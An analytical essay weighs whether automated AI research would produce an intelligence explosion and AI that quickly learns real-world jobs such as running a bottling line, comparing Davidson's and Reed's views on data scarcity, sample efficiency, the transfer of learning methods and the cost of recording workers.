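*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is somewhat more favourable to an explosion. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research that AI produces with each unit of computing power. Both must improve quickly, because neither can make up for the other. For example, with half of the tasks automated, research output in the model can rise at most about sixfold, however many AI researchers are running, because people still have to do the other half.

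Tadepalli expresses the two rates of improvement as returns, each of which must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges, and 49% of runs produced an explosion. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth did, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

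Tadepalli estimates the growth in AI's abilities from the length of software and research tasks that models can complete. This measures narrow capability, so the 49% is not an estimate of the chance of a generally expert AI. Tadepalli's model also has no term for data and omits possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

### Whether AI research has enough data

Data never limited narrow skill in the worked example, but Reed thinks they would. According to Transformer, which interviewed him, AI research consists of many skills that each take real-world experience to learn. They include writing clean code, designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research programmes at once, improving the systems that generate training data, running computer clusters the size of small cities, and research "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Reed also lists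 making chips, which a software-driven explosion can do without, but it would need the other skills. Public code provides a record of programming, but researchers rarely write down why they abandoned an experiment after two days.

AI companies are unusually well placed to fill these gaps because AI research takes place in their own offices. Chan and colleagues describe the companies' data on their own workflows as unmatched. They also point out that AI agents can change a training procedure, run it and soon see whether it helped, while research in biology may have to wait for slower and noisier results. In the Forethought essay, Davidson writes that a company whose AI handles a research task badly could study the failures closely, then have AI systems spend a long time writing demonstrations, tests and practice environments for that task. The company's own researchers could help until the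 systems surpassed them. To do the same for the bottling line, the company would first need a bottler's permission to work there.

Davidson nevertheless accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is abundant, but demonstrations of good research taste are much scarcer. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the work. Building these environments also requires experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for leading AI developers, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" to hire for environments that train models to resist attacks.

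Even with access to the work, an AI may also be slow to learn some parts of it. An AI trying to make a calculation run faster on a chip may get a score in minutes and can practise hundreds of times a day. But it may take a full training run to show whether a new design for a frontier model works well. Chan and colleagues say that such runs can take three months or more, so a company that does one at a time gets at most four results a year. Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at larger scales, and it is still unclear how often they do.

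In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow for a rapid takeoff. AI agents can already lower a model's loss on test text by themselves, but a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to users. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together and improve many measures at once. Lambert says that in the training after the main run, over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at other things. He recalls similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, an attempt to automate model design, but says it never changed his job.

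The evidence on these skills is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Choosing the next step in a research project is closer to taste. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research programme, but the result is some evidence that models are improving in a part of research where records are scarce.

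AI research is therefore data-rich in some parts and data-poor in others, and this could produce a short burst of progress instead of an explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI cuts the amount needed for one of them to a hundredth. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01. Improving the same process further can save at most another 0.01 units, so further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures, the basic designs of networks.

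Finding a better learning method is probably among the parts of AI research that are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that automated researchers will make steady gains on benchmarks but remain weaker at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. Reed likewise doubts that an automated researcher would be good at finding new paradigms. If they are right, the AI could become much better at AI research and still learn slowly on the bottling line. But Cunningham and colleagues also say that a narrow system might find a highly sample-efficient algorithm while trying to raise its benchmark scores, which could quickly make its progress broad.

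### Davidson's two brakes

Suppose that AI systems do come to match a company's researchers. Davidson expects two further shortages of data to slow them down.

An AI might match people on existing techniques but fall below them on techniques it invents. The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models, and their expertise in it comes largely from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about it. An AI that invents a replacement would have nothing comparable to learn from. Davidson compares this with general relativity, which physicists now understand far better than Einstein did in 1917. He calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

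The very low scores on *EsoLang-Bench*, which uses obscure programming languages, illustrate this worry. Davidson expects AI to invent better programming languages during an explosion, and those would start with no public code. A company could have its AI systems write a large and varied body of examples for each invention, but this takes computing power, and synthetic data often teach models less than human writing does. The company could instead avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would lose whatever they would have contributed. An AI laboratory would have one advantage over a human inventor, because it could keep a complete record of the experiments that led to a technique, including the failures, and train the next model on that record.

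The other constraint is data quality. Filtered text, expert demonstrations and practice environments built from existing software all depend on skill that somebody already has. An AI that designs experiments better than any person cannot learn much from an expert's demonstration, so somebody has to create better data from scratch.

AI systems could produce good training data by thinking for longer. One might spend a hundred hours designing an experiment and then run it to check the design. The next model could then train to produce equally good designs in an hour. Davidson considers this possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. He notes that reinforcement learning already produces data better than human work in some areas. The method is less promising for research taste, where checking an answer may take months.

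Davidson thinks both sources of delay are fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. He points out that data in many areas are already close to the best human quality. If progress in those areas has not slowed, which he finds plausible but does not establish, then the slowdown from passing that level is probably small.

### Whether a handicap would stop the acceleration

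Davidson's main argument is that the brakes lengthen every step of the explosion by about the same proportion, so if each step would have been shorter than the one before, it still will be. To test this, suppose the first step takes ten months with no shortage of data and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before.

| Effect of missing data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total, however many steps |
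|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 33 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 15 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 50 months |
| Handicap of 1.2, multiplied by 1.2 at each step | 12 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 75 months |
| Handicap of 1.5, multiplied by 1.5 at each step | 15 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 17.4 | No limit |

Davidson is right about a constant handicap. Each step still takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and the whole process takes 50% longer. But if the handicap grows 1.5-fold at each step, every step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the handicap grows less than 1/0.7, or about 1.43-fold, per step. That threshold would be much lower if the explosion were weaker. If each step would otherwise take 0.95 times as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by 6% per step would be enough to stop the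 acceleration.

In terms of Cunningham and colleagues' model, a constant handicap does not change the elasticities, while a growing one lowers their total. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on how the handicap changes, and he gives more than one account of this. In his summary, he says that every new paradigm starts without a body of writing about it, which makes each step harder by roughly the same amount. Later he says that the handicap disappears once AI systems can master concepts missing from the human-written data. A vanishing handicap would favor the explosion more than a constant one.

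The handicap might also grow, for two reasons. The first new technique will probably be a variation on the Transformer, so much of what people have written will still help, but the fifth may have little in common with anything people have written about. Better research might also take longer to check, if the remaining improvements show up only in large experiments. Better sample efficiency would counteract both effects, but nobody has measured whether it would outweigh them. The only argument for a constant handicap is that there is no obvious reason for it to change.

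A constant handicap that begins partway through could also lead a forecaster to think the acceleration has ended. If the handicap first applies at step 3 in the table, the steps take 10, 7, 7.4 and 5.1 months, so progress slows slightly at the third step and then speeds up again.

### Whether an uneven system can improve itself

Broad skill might be one of the conditions for an intelligence explosion, as well as a result of one. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) used "spikiness" to mean uneven skill, such as strength in mathematics but weakness in creative writing. The founder thought less spikiness might make rapid acceleration more likely, because models could then improve themselves in every respect that matters instead of getting stuck where they are weak.

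Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or non-profits. The researchers found them through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations, so the sample is not random. Only one person developed the categories for the answers. The remark about spikiness is one founder's opinion and predates the systems of 2026. Its reasoning is useful, but it is weak evidence of what experts believe.

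The reasoning is sound for skills that AI research uses. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. A system that was good at programming but bad at choosing experiments would get stuck in the way the founder describes. But creative writing is a poor example, because a model can design a better learning algorithm without being able to write a good short story. An explosion requires fairly even skill within AI research, but it could begin while the system was still bad at unrelated work such as bottling.

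Even so, if parts of AI research are data-poor, as the founder says, a system that can do all of it has acquired skills for which few records existed. The company may have recorded its own researchers for a year and built a training environment for each weakness. That would not help with the bottling line, where the company has no staff to record. Or the system may have learned research taste from about as many examples as a doctoral student sees, which would be good evidence that it could learn other trades quickly too.

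Another participant in the study, a researcher at a large technology company, suggested testing how well a model judges research ideas in an area whose papers were not in its training data. This could help tell these cases apart. If a company's automated researcher did well only in areas where the company had supplied demonstrations, its success at AI research would be little reason to expect it to learn bottling quickly.

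## Whether a learning method found in a laboratory would work elsewhere

An AI that had mastered every part of AI research might still know nothing about filling machines, but it could look for a better way to learn about them. Davidson's optimism in the Forethought essay about the year after an intelligence explosion rests on this possibility.

1. During a software-driven intelligence explosion, automated researchers will find a way of learning that is about as sample-efficient as a person's, or better.
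2. A way of learning that works in one area tends to work in very different areas, even though a trained network does not.
3. After the explosion, an AI will therefore need no more experience than a person to learn an unfamiliar job.
4. AI companies can get that much experience of most jobs within months, so AI systems will soon learn most jobs.

Davidson's argument requires a learning method that keeps its sample efficiency in a new field. It isn't enough for the method to reach a high standard after enough practice, as AlphaZero does in both Go and chess. If the method lets an AI learn programming from a thousandth of the data that today's models need, it must reduce the data needed for the bottling line by a similar factor. A method that needed a million hours of recordings to learn bottling would be little use to the manufacturer, even if it worked in the end. The argument doesn't require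 the trained model to be ready for every job on its first day, and Davidson grants that it would not be.

### Whether inefficient learners could invent an efficient one

The automated researchers would themselves be slow to learn from scarce data, at least at first. Dwarkesh Patel ended his June essay by asking whether such systems could still solve the remaining research problems, and promised to answer in a later post. He seems to have answered in November with *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), which forecast AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer.

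Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, in 88 hours. Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. He thinks asking such questions matters less in AI research, because a company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, and can find out by trying it.

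Patel's example is the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could help pass information across long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If the next big advance also combines known ideas, a persistent AI that has read everything might well find it.

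However, the Transformer is an awkward precedent for a gain in sample efficiency, because its great advantage was making it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. An AI that could have invented it in 2015 would have shown that it could find a better way to use plentiful data, which is a different problem from learning from little data.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly separates engineering from ideas. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run training across many chips. He thinks experiments will become far easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature". His view also explains why some researchers, who see the engineering part of their work speeding up, expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs soon.

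In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will yield AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. These estimates cover much more than the discovery of a learning method, so they are only an indirect guide to whether automated researchers would find one.

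### Four possible routes

Davidson expects some combination of better training algorithms, in-context learning, synthetic data and new paradigms to reach human sample efficiency. He is unsure about training algorithms. Such efficiency is possible, since people have it, but it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured something close to this. They trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

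A factor of 3.7 over six years is about 24% a year. At that pace, ten years of progress would bring a factor of about 9, and a thousandfold gain would take about 32 years. The gain from an explosion therefore depends heavily on how many years of progress it compresses into one year. This calculation is only a rough guide to sample efficiency, because Patel and Han measured savings in computing power. It may also understate progress at the largest companies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods bring small or even negative benefits in small training runs and become more useful as the runs grow.

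Patel does not regard the importance of data as an obstacle. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the text collections improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. That is a good reply for the general text used early in training. It is weaker for the demonstrations and practice tasks that companies add afterwards, which by his own account in June required hundreds of experts for each skill.

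Davidson is more hopeful about in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does and uses them more flexibly. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, support his view, since the model finished most levels in fewer moves than people. The main drawback of in-context learning is how much memory it uses. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its input, which is about 35 million times the 0.075 bits its weights take up for each token in its training data.

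If the logs and notes from an apprentice's three months on the bottling line came to five million tokens, they would fill 1.6 terabytes of working memory at 320 kilobytes per token, not counting camera footage. Some newer designs store less per token, but a model that compresses its experience heavily may lose some of the detail that makes in-context learning so efficient. Davidson thinks that models will need to keep a record of internal "thoughts" instead of words, so that they can build up new concepts on the job. Researchers call this format neuralese.

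In-context learning also blurs the distinction between a training algorithm and a trained network, on which Davidson's argument depends. A training algorithm exists before the network does, so the poor generalisation of trained networks is little evidence about the algorithm. But a network acquires its ability to learn in context through training, and stores it in its weights with everything else it has learned. A model that has practised learning unfamiliar code libraries might be much slower to learn how to use an unfamiliar machine. The evidence about trained networks therefore still applies to the route that Davidson considers likely to work. Astra's results suggest that the ability extends to some new games, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar its practice was to those games.

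Davidson counts synthetic data as a gain in sample efficiency because he is concerned with how much real-world data an AI needs. One of his examples is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to learn more from each hour of play. Another is self-distillation, in which a model is given extra information about a task, such as a correction to its own attempt, and then trained to do as well without it.

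According to Transformer, synthetic data already fill gaps fairly well in mathematics and programming. An AI can generate many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. On the bottling line, it could turn one recorded jam into a hundred variations, but it would have no equally reliable way to discard variations that could never happen.

More practice might also make up for slow learning. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's prediction that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more RL environments than exist today. A model with that much practice could become expert in many fields without becoming more sample-efficient. But the engineers would have to understand each field well enough to build its environments, which is easier for accounting software than for a negotiation.

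New paradigms are the hardest of Davidson's routes to assess, because most of the evidence is people's willingness to bet on them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left leading companies to try other approaches. Some are building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change. Others rely purely on reinforcement learning, or combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The article finds little hard evidence that the present approach is about to stop working, so these researchers are acting largely on a hunch. Davidson replies that automated researchers could explore many new approaches in parallel. They would still need a good way to tell which is best.

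### Earlier cases of transfer

Davidson's case for transfer relies on learning methods that succeeded in fields very different from those they were developed in. AlphaZero produced strong players of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For each of the three, it started with an untrained network, was given the exact rules, and played millions of games against itself. Both players can see the whole board in these games, but investors in a Series B negotiation conceal how much they would pay, so the procedure would need major changes to work there.

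The Transformer's inventors wanted to improve translation, and the same design also worked for text prediction, images, audio and the control of robots. This is good evidence that a learning method can succeed in fields its inventors did not have in mind. But researchers had to supply a lot of new data for each field. Dwarkesh Patel reported in a June essay that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to learn complex, open-ended tasks. By contrast, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours.

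Patel also cites the methods used to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers debugged these methods on school mathematics and simple programming, and the methods now help in many other fields. With these methods too, companies have had to buy practice tasks for one skill after another.

All of these methods are famous partly because they transferred, and methods that led one field but failed in the next are harder to recall. A fairer count would include every method that led some field in, say, 2017, and measure how many later did well elsewhere. Davidson limits his claim to methods that don't look highly specialised to their first field, which excludes some failures. But it can be hard to see that a method depends on some feature of a field until someone tries it where that feature is missing.

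A Google DeepMind team led by Junhyuk Oh published an experiment in *Nature* in 2025 that is closer to what Davidson has in mind, because a machine discovered the learning method. The team had many agents play Atari video games and had a program repeatedly adjust their learning rule to raise their scores. When used to train new agents, the finished rule beat several methods designed by people, including on games not used to discover it. A rule discovered on a larger and more varied collection of games did better still on unfamiliar ones.

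This is direct evidence that a learning rule found in one set of environments can work in others, and that variety helps. But every environment was a game with a score, and the new agents still needed a lot of play, so the experiment does not show that a highly sample-efficient method would stay that efficient in a factory.

Human learning is the only example of learning that is both very general and very sample-efficient. Davidson emphasises that it evolved through selection for skills like hunting on the savanna, not for reading or abstract mathematics, yet it now copes with every job in a modern economy. He thinks AI companies are far better placed than evolution was, because they can deliberately aim for transfer and measure it as they go.

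The comparison makes human learning look a little more general than it is. People invented accountancy, writing and factory work, and they kept the versions that people could learn. An alphabet that no child could learn would have died out. Some of the apparent transfer therefore comes from people fitting their work to the way they learn. An AI would get the same advantage only if the same things were easy for it to learn.

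Evolution has also produced a huge number of other learners, and none of them can do algebra. This weakens any claim that a useful way of learning will usually turn out to be general. Davidson can still reply that a company would keep searching until it found a general one, though this assumes that the company would recognise it.

### Choosing between learning methods

Reed doubts that a learning method found in a laboratory would work elsewhere. He asks how automated researchers in a secluded data centre could develop an excellent method for learning on the job without a diverse set of problems to learn from. In his example, Claude 8 has to check whether its new algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Its only measure is a test called Become-POTUS, and it could keep raising the score on that test without learning anything about voters.

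Reed also appeals to evolution, which he thinks involved the varied problems that a data centre lacks. He is probably right that the problems were varied, since people on the savanna had to find food, make tools, bring up children and judge whom to trust. But none of these problems came from a modern economy, and the way of learning that they produced still works in one. The human case therefore supports Reed's demand for varied problems better than his claim that they must come from deployment.

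Davidson suggests that the company could develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and keep revising it until it transfers well. A method developed on coding and mathematics might be tested on learning general computer use, the online game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system. If the method transfers across differences this large, Davidson regards real work as one further step.

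Patel proposes measures that do not depend on how an AI is designed, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on text from before 1700. The game is the more useful measure for this purpose, because Einstein relied on physics and mathematics from the two centuries after 1700. A system could therefore fail the relativity test and still learn jobs faster than any person.

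Patel also suggests measuring the loss on held-out text, which the company has kept out of training. This is easy and exact, but the result depends heavily on where the text comes from. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so the figures show that its models have become much better at predicting OpenAI's code. That could happen without any improvement in how they learn about bottling. Larger models or more training on similar code would also lower the loss.

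The value of digital tests depends on how closely success in them goes with success at real work. Suppose that an AI invents 1,000 learning methods. Measure each method's digital score in standard deviations above the average, and do the same for the score that it would get on real jobs. If both scores follow a bell curve and ρ is the correlation between them,

expected real score = ρ × digital score

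The best of 1,000 methods will typically have a digital score of about 3.2. If ρ is 0.5, its expected score on real jobs is 1.6. If ρ is 0.1, its expected score is only about 0.3, even though it does just as well on the company's own tests. Reed in effect expects ρ to be low.

Trying even a few methods on real jobs can greatly improve the company's choice. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the company tries the ten methods with the best digital scores on real jobs. Their digital scores average about 2.67, so their real scores should average about 1.33, with a spread of about 0.87 around what the digital scores predict. The best of ten is usually about 1.54 spreads above the average, which adds another 1.33. The company can expect its chosen method to score about 2.7 on real jobs, compared with 1.6 if it used digital tests alone and 3.2 if it tried all 1,000 methods on real jobs.

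This supports Davidson's argument, but it assumes that the real trials are accurate and cover the work that matters. Ten trials on bottling lines would reveal little about negotiation. If the company revises its methods after each round and then reuses the same plant, the resulting method may suit that plant in particular. To check for this, the company would have to reserve some workplaces for a final test.

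Another difficulty is that digital tasks may share features that real work lacks. A program can usually restart a digital task from exactly the same point, try a thousand variations at once and record everything that happens. A learning method could rely on these features and still do well on every held-out digital task. At the plant, the AI can't restore the filler to its state before a bad adjustment, and every experiment uses up bottles.

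Davidson expects companies to build virtual tasks that resemble real work, using information from the internet, paid experts and businesses that already use AI. Companies could forbid restarts and delay the score until the end of a simulated shift. This would address the known differences between the virtual tasks and real work, but they would still need real trials to find unknown ones. Some trials would take weeks even if the AI worked very fast.

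The ranking can also change with the size of the training run. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a change to the network design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run but 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. A rival change that improved efficiency 1.3-fold at every size would beat it in small runs. Davidson thinks such effects would probably not slow an intelligence explosion much, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. But to choose the best learner, a company would still have to test some candidates in large, expensive runs.

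### Evidence that would decide between Davidson and Reed

Researchers could estimate ρ with existing learning methods. They would take perhaps thirty published methods, use each to train a model on the same digital tasks, and rank them by how much practice each needed to reach a set standard. They would then repeat the ranking on several kinds of real work, such as sorting parts with a robot arm, answering a firm's customers and adjusting a packaging machine. If the two rankings largely agreed, Reed's objection would be much weaker. If they were nearly unrelated, a company could not safely choose a method by its digital results. Because today's methods are much alike, even close agreement would leave some doubt about whether the same would be true of radically new methods.

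If a company claimed to have found a highly sample-efficient method, outsiders could test the claim more directly. The company would stop changing the method and hand it to the outsiders, who would choose jobs that the developers had not considered. They would then count the hours of experience that the new method, an older method and human apprentices each needed to reach the same standard.

Suppose the new method learns an unfamiliar programming tool in 10 hours, compared with 10,000 for the old one. If it also cuts the time needed to learn the bottling line from 50,000 hours to 50, it keeps its thousandfold advantage, as Davidson would predict. If it still needs 10,000 hours on the line, its advantage shrinks to fivefold. The method would then have transferred in the ordinary sense, but hiring an apprentice would still be a better choice for the plant.

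Video games may provide an earlier clue. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil predicted that by next year AIs would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store for computer games. If an AI could do this with games released after its training, and with no more play than a person needs, that would be strong evidence that a learning method can work across very different digital tasks. If developers first trained it for thousands of hours on each game, the result would mainly show that the games were available to practise on. Erdil also expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by then. Here too, the number of hours a robot needs to practise the next household chore would be much more informative than its folding speed.

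## How long it would take to collect or simulate the missing data

Even an AI that learned as quickly as a person would need something to learn from. At the bottling plant, that could be recordings of operators, a realistic simulation or time on the line. Reed expects companies to take years to get such material for most of the economy, while Davidson expects it to take months.

### What the written record leaves out

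Reed argues that the training text for most work consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps involved. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes well about Dominion but doesn't play it very well. A model that trains on advice learns to produce text that looks like good advice, whether or not following it would win a game.

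Reed also guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours of work to get AI to its present level at programming. He thinks most other work today is like programming without the internet, and this is why he thinks better sample efficiency can't help.

But his estimate of tens of billions of hours is for today's methods. If a better method needed a thousandth as much data, tens of millions of hours would be enough, and companies could plausibly collect that. The current lack of data is therefore a reason to expect a delay, and its length depends on sample efficiency after all.

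Descriptions may also teach more than Reed allows. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines an AI that has read only texts written up to 1601 and has to predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal about the position of Mars. Working out the laws of planetary motion would improve the AI's predictions, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the network had worked them out. The AI would therefore learn laws that Brahe himself never found.

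This argument is good for Brahe's journal, which is full of measurements, but much weaker for a bottling manual, because a model can predict most of a manual by knowing what manuals usually contain. The plant's fault log is more like the journal if it records the time of each jam, the operator's adjustment and whether the jam came back. A model would have to understand something about the filling machine to predict those entries well.

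Even suitable records may not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that language models trained on orbits fail to apply Newton's mechanics. The models may have learned rules of thumb that fit the orbits in their training data. Similar rules might work well enough on the bottling line, then fail when the plant switched to a lighter bottle.

Recordings of skilled people are more promising, because a learner can test itself against them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) points out that chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, then look it up. An AI could do the same with a video of an experienced bottler. The paper suggests that an AI could also learn about social behaviour from YouTube, forums and mailing lists. Some of that would help with a Series B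 negotiation, but founders and investors mostly negotiate in private.

Some information doesn't exist until people do business with one another, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. If a manufacturer has three new drinks, nobody knows which will sell best until shops stock them, not even the customers. An AI in a data centre couldn't reliably simulate customers' choices, however intelligent it was.

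Reed is right about the drinks, but an experienced product manager doesn't know which one will sell either. Her skill is in setting up a trial in a few shops and interpreting the sales. An AI could have the same skill and still need the trial. Likewise, a good negotiator finds out during the talks how much an investor will pay. Hayek's point is therefore a better objection to the claim that an AI could far surpass people without leaving the data centre, which is Reed's main target, than to the claim that one could reach expert level.

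Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the related worry that the work may change when AI systems start doing it. Investors might bargain differently with an AI than with a founder, and then recordings of founders would be misleading. Companies would find out only by putting the AI to work.

### How long recording would take

Davidson suggests in the Forethought essay that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which he says would give an AI 300 years' worth of experience within four months. The figure is correct if he means working years, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year accumulate about 333 of them. At 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly 667,000 hours of recordings for each job.

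Whether that is enough depends on the learner. Take a job that a person needs 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to master. If 1,000 workers supply 8,000 hours of recordings a day, and the AI needs k times as much experience as a person, the collection takes

10,000 × k / 8,000 working days

If the AI needs only as much data as a human to learn a task (k = 1), the company can collect enough recordings in 1.25 working days. If it needs 1,000 times as much (k = 1,000), collection takes 1,250 working days, or about five years. Davidson's four months are enough only if k is about 67 or less. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for driving put k at 1,000 or more for today's methods, so Davidson's plan depends on a method that can learn from much less data.

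The table gives the collection time for different values of k, assuming 250 working days a year.

| Experience the AI needs | 1,000 workers recorded | 50 workers recorded | One worker recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as a person | 1.25 days | 25 days | 5 years |
| 10 times as much | 12.5 days | 1 year | 50 years |
| 100 times as much | 125 days | 10 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 5 years | 100 years | 5,000 years |

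For common jobs, a company can make up for an AI's slow learning by recording more people. Even if the AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 15,000 workers could provide the necessary ten million hours in four months. Paying them an extra $10 an hour to wear a camera while doing their normal jobs would cost $100 million. Davidson's 667,000 hours would cost under $7 million. For a thousand jobs, the totals would be $100 billion and about $7 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing, so the cheaper plan looks affordable.

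Collecting millions of hours of data is also realistic where the work already involves cameras. Transport Topics reports that the chipmaker Nvidia and the ride-hailing company Uber are working together to collect millions of hours of driving data for robotaxis.

Recording more people doesn't help with knowledge that only one person has. Davidson expects an AI to learn skills specific to a role by "shadowing" the person who does the job, and he accepts that this is slower. The last column of the table is too pessimistic for most of these cases, because the AI could learn the general trade from other people first. Perhaps only 500 hours of the job are specific to this plant. An AI with human sample efficiency could learn that part in about 63 working days, but one that needed a thousand times as much experience would take 250 years.

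A thousand short recordings would also capture different events from one long career. If a fault strikes each bottling line once in ten years, four months of recordings from 1,000 lines would show it about 33 times, whereas most operators with five years' experience would never have seen it. But none of those recordings would show from start to finish what happens when a plant skips maintenance for three years, and they might also miss the summer rush.

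A company may also need several attempts before it knows what to record. Reed discussed an extreme case with Transformer, in which every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates the job and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that the company would first need months of data, that the first round wouldn't work, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take even longer. He thinks small delays like these could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, thinks plain recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current methods.

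Davidson would reply that people learn from messy experience and that the new learning method would too. If so, McIntyre's experience with current methods is a poor guide to the year after an intelligence explosion. Reed's expectation that the first round would fail is harder to dismiss, because a camera doesn't record how tight a bolt feels or why an operator left a setting alone. The company might discover only after training that it needed sensors on the tools or a spoken commentary, and would then have to record the work again.

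### Results that take years

Collecting more recordings can't speed up a result that takes years to arrive. If a founder learns only after five years whether the terms of a Series B were good, an AI that tries a new way of negotiating will also have to wait five years to learn whether it worked. If it then changes its approach and tries again, the second result arrives after ten. Transformer gives a more extreme example of an AI that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Both sides of the debate accept that some such delays will remain.

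Old records can shorten the wait. The result of a deal that closed five years ago is already known, so an AI could learn from it at once if the founder kept the emails and drafts. For a newer deal, it could use an early sign of success, such as the company's valuation in its next funding round. But such signs can mislead, since a high valuation may come with terms that later cause the founder to lose control of the company.

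An AI can also copy a skilled negotiator without waiting for results, if somebody knows which negotiators are skilled. An experienced negotiator may have seen how only a few deals turned out after five years, so an AI would need to wait for slow results more to surpass people than to match them.

In some fields, an AI would not have to be very good to match experienced people. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff do not. Weather forecasters meet the same kind of problem every day and soon find out whether they were right. Where feedback is poor, experienced people may be little better than novices. An AI that imitated them could reach their level and still make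 bad decisions, and more recordings of the same people wouldn't fix that.

### When simulated practice is enough

Simulation can replace real experience when the designers know the rules, as with AlphaZero and chess. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts chess with social interaction, where an AI can simulate people only as well as it already understands them. Transformer describes this as a catch-22, since the simulation is meant to make up for a lack of real data, but the AI needs real data to build a good one.

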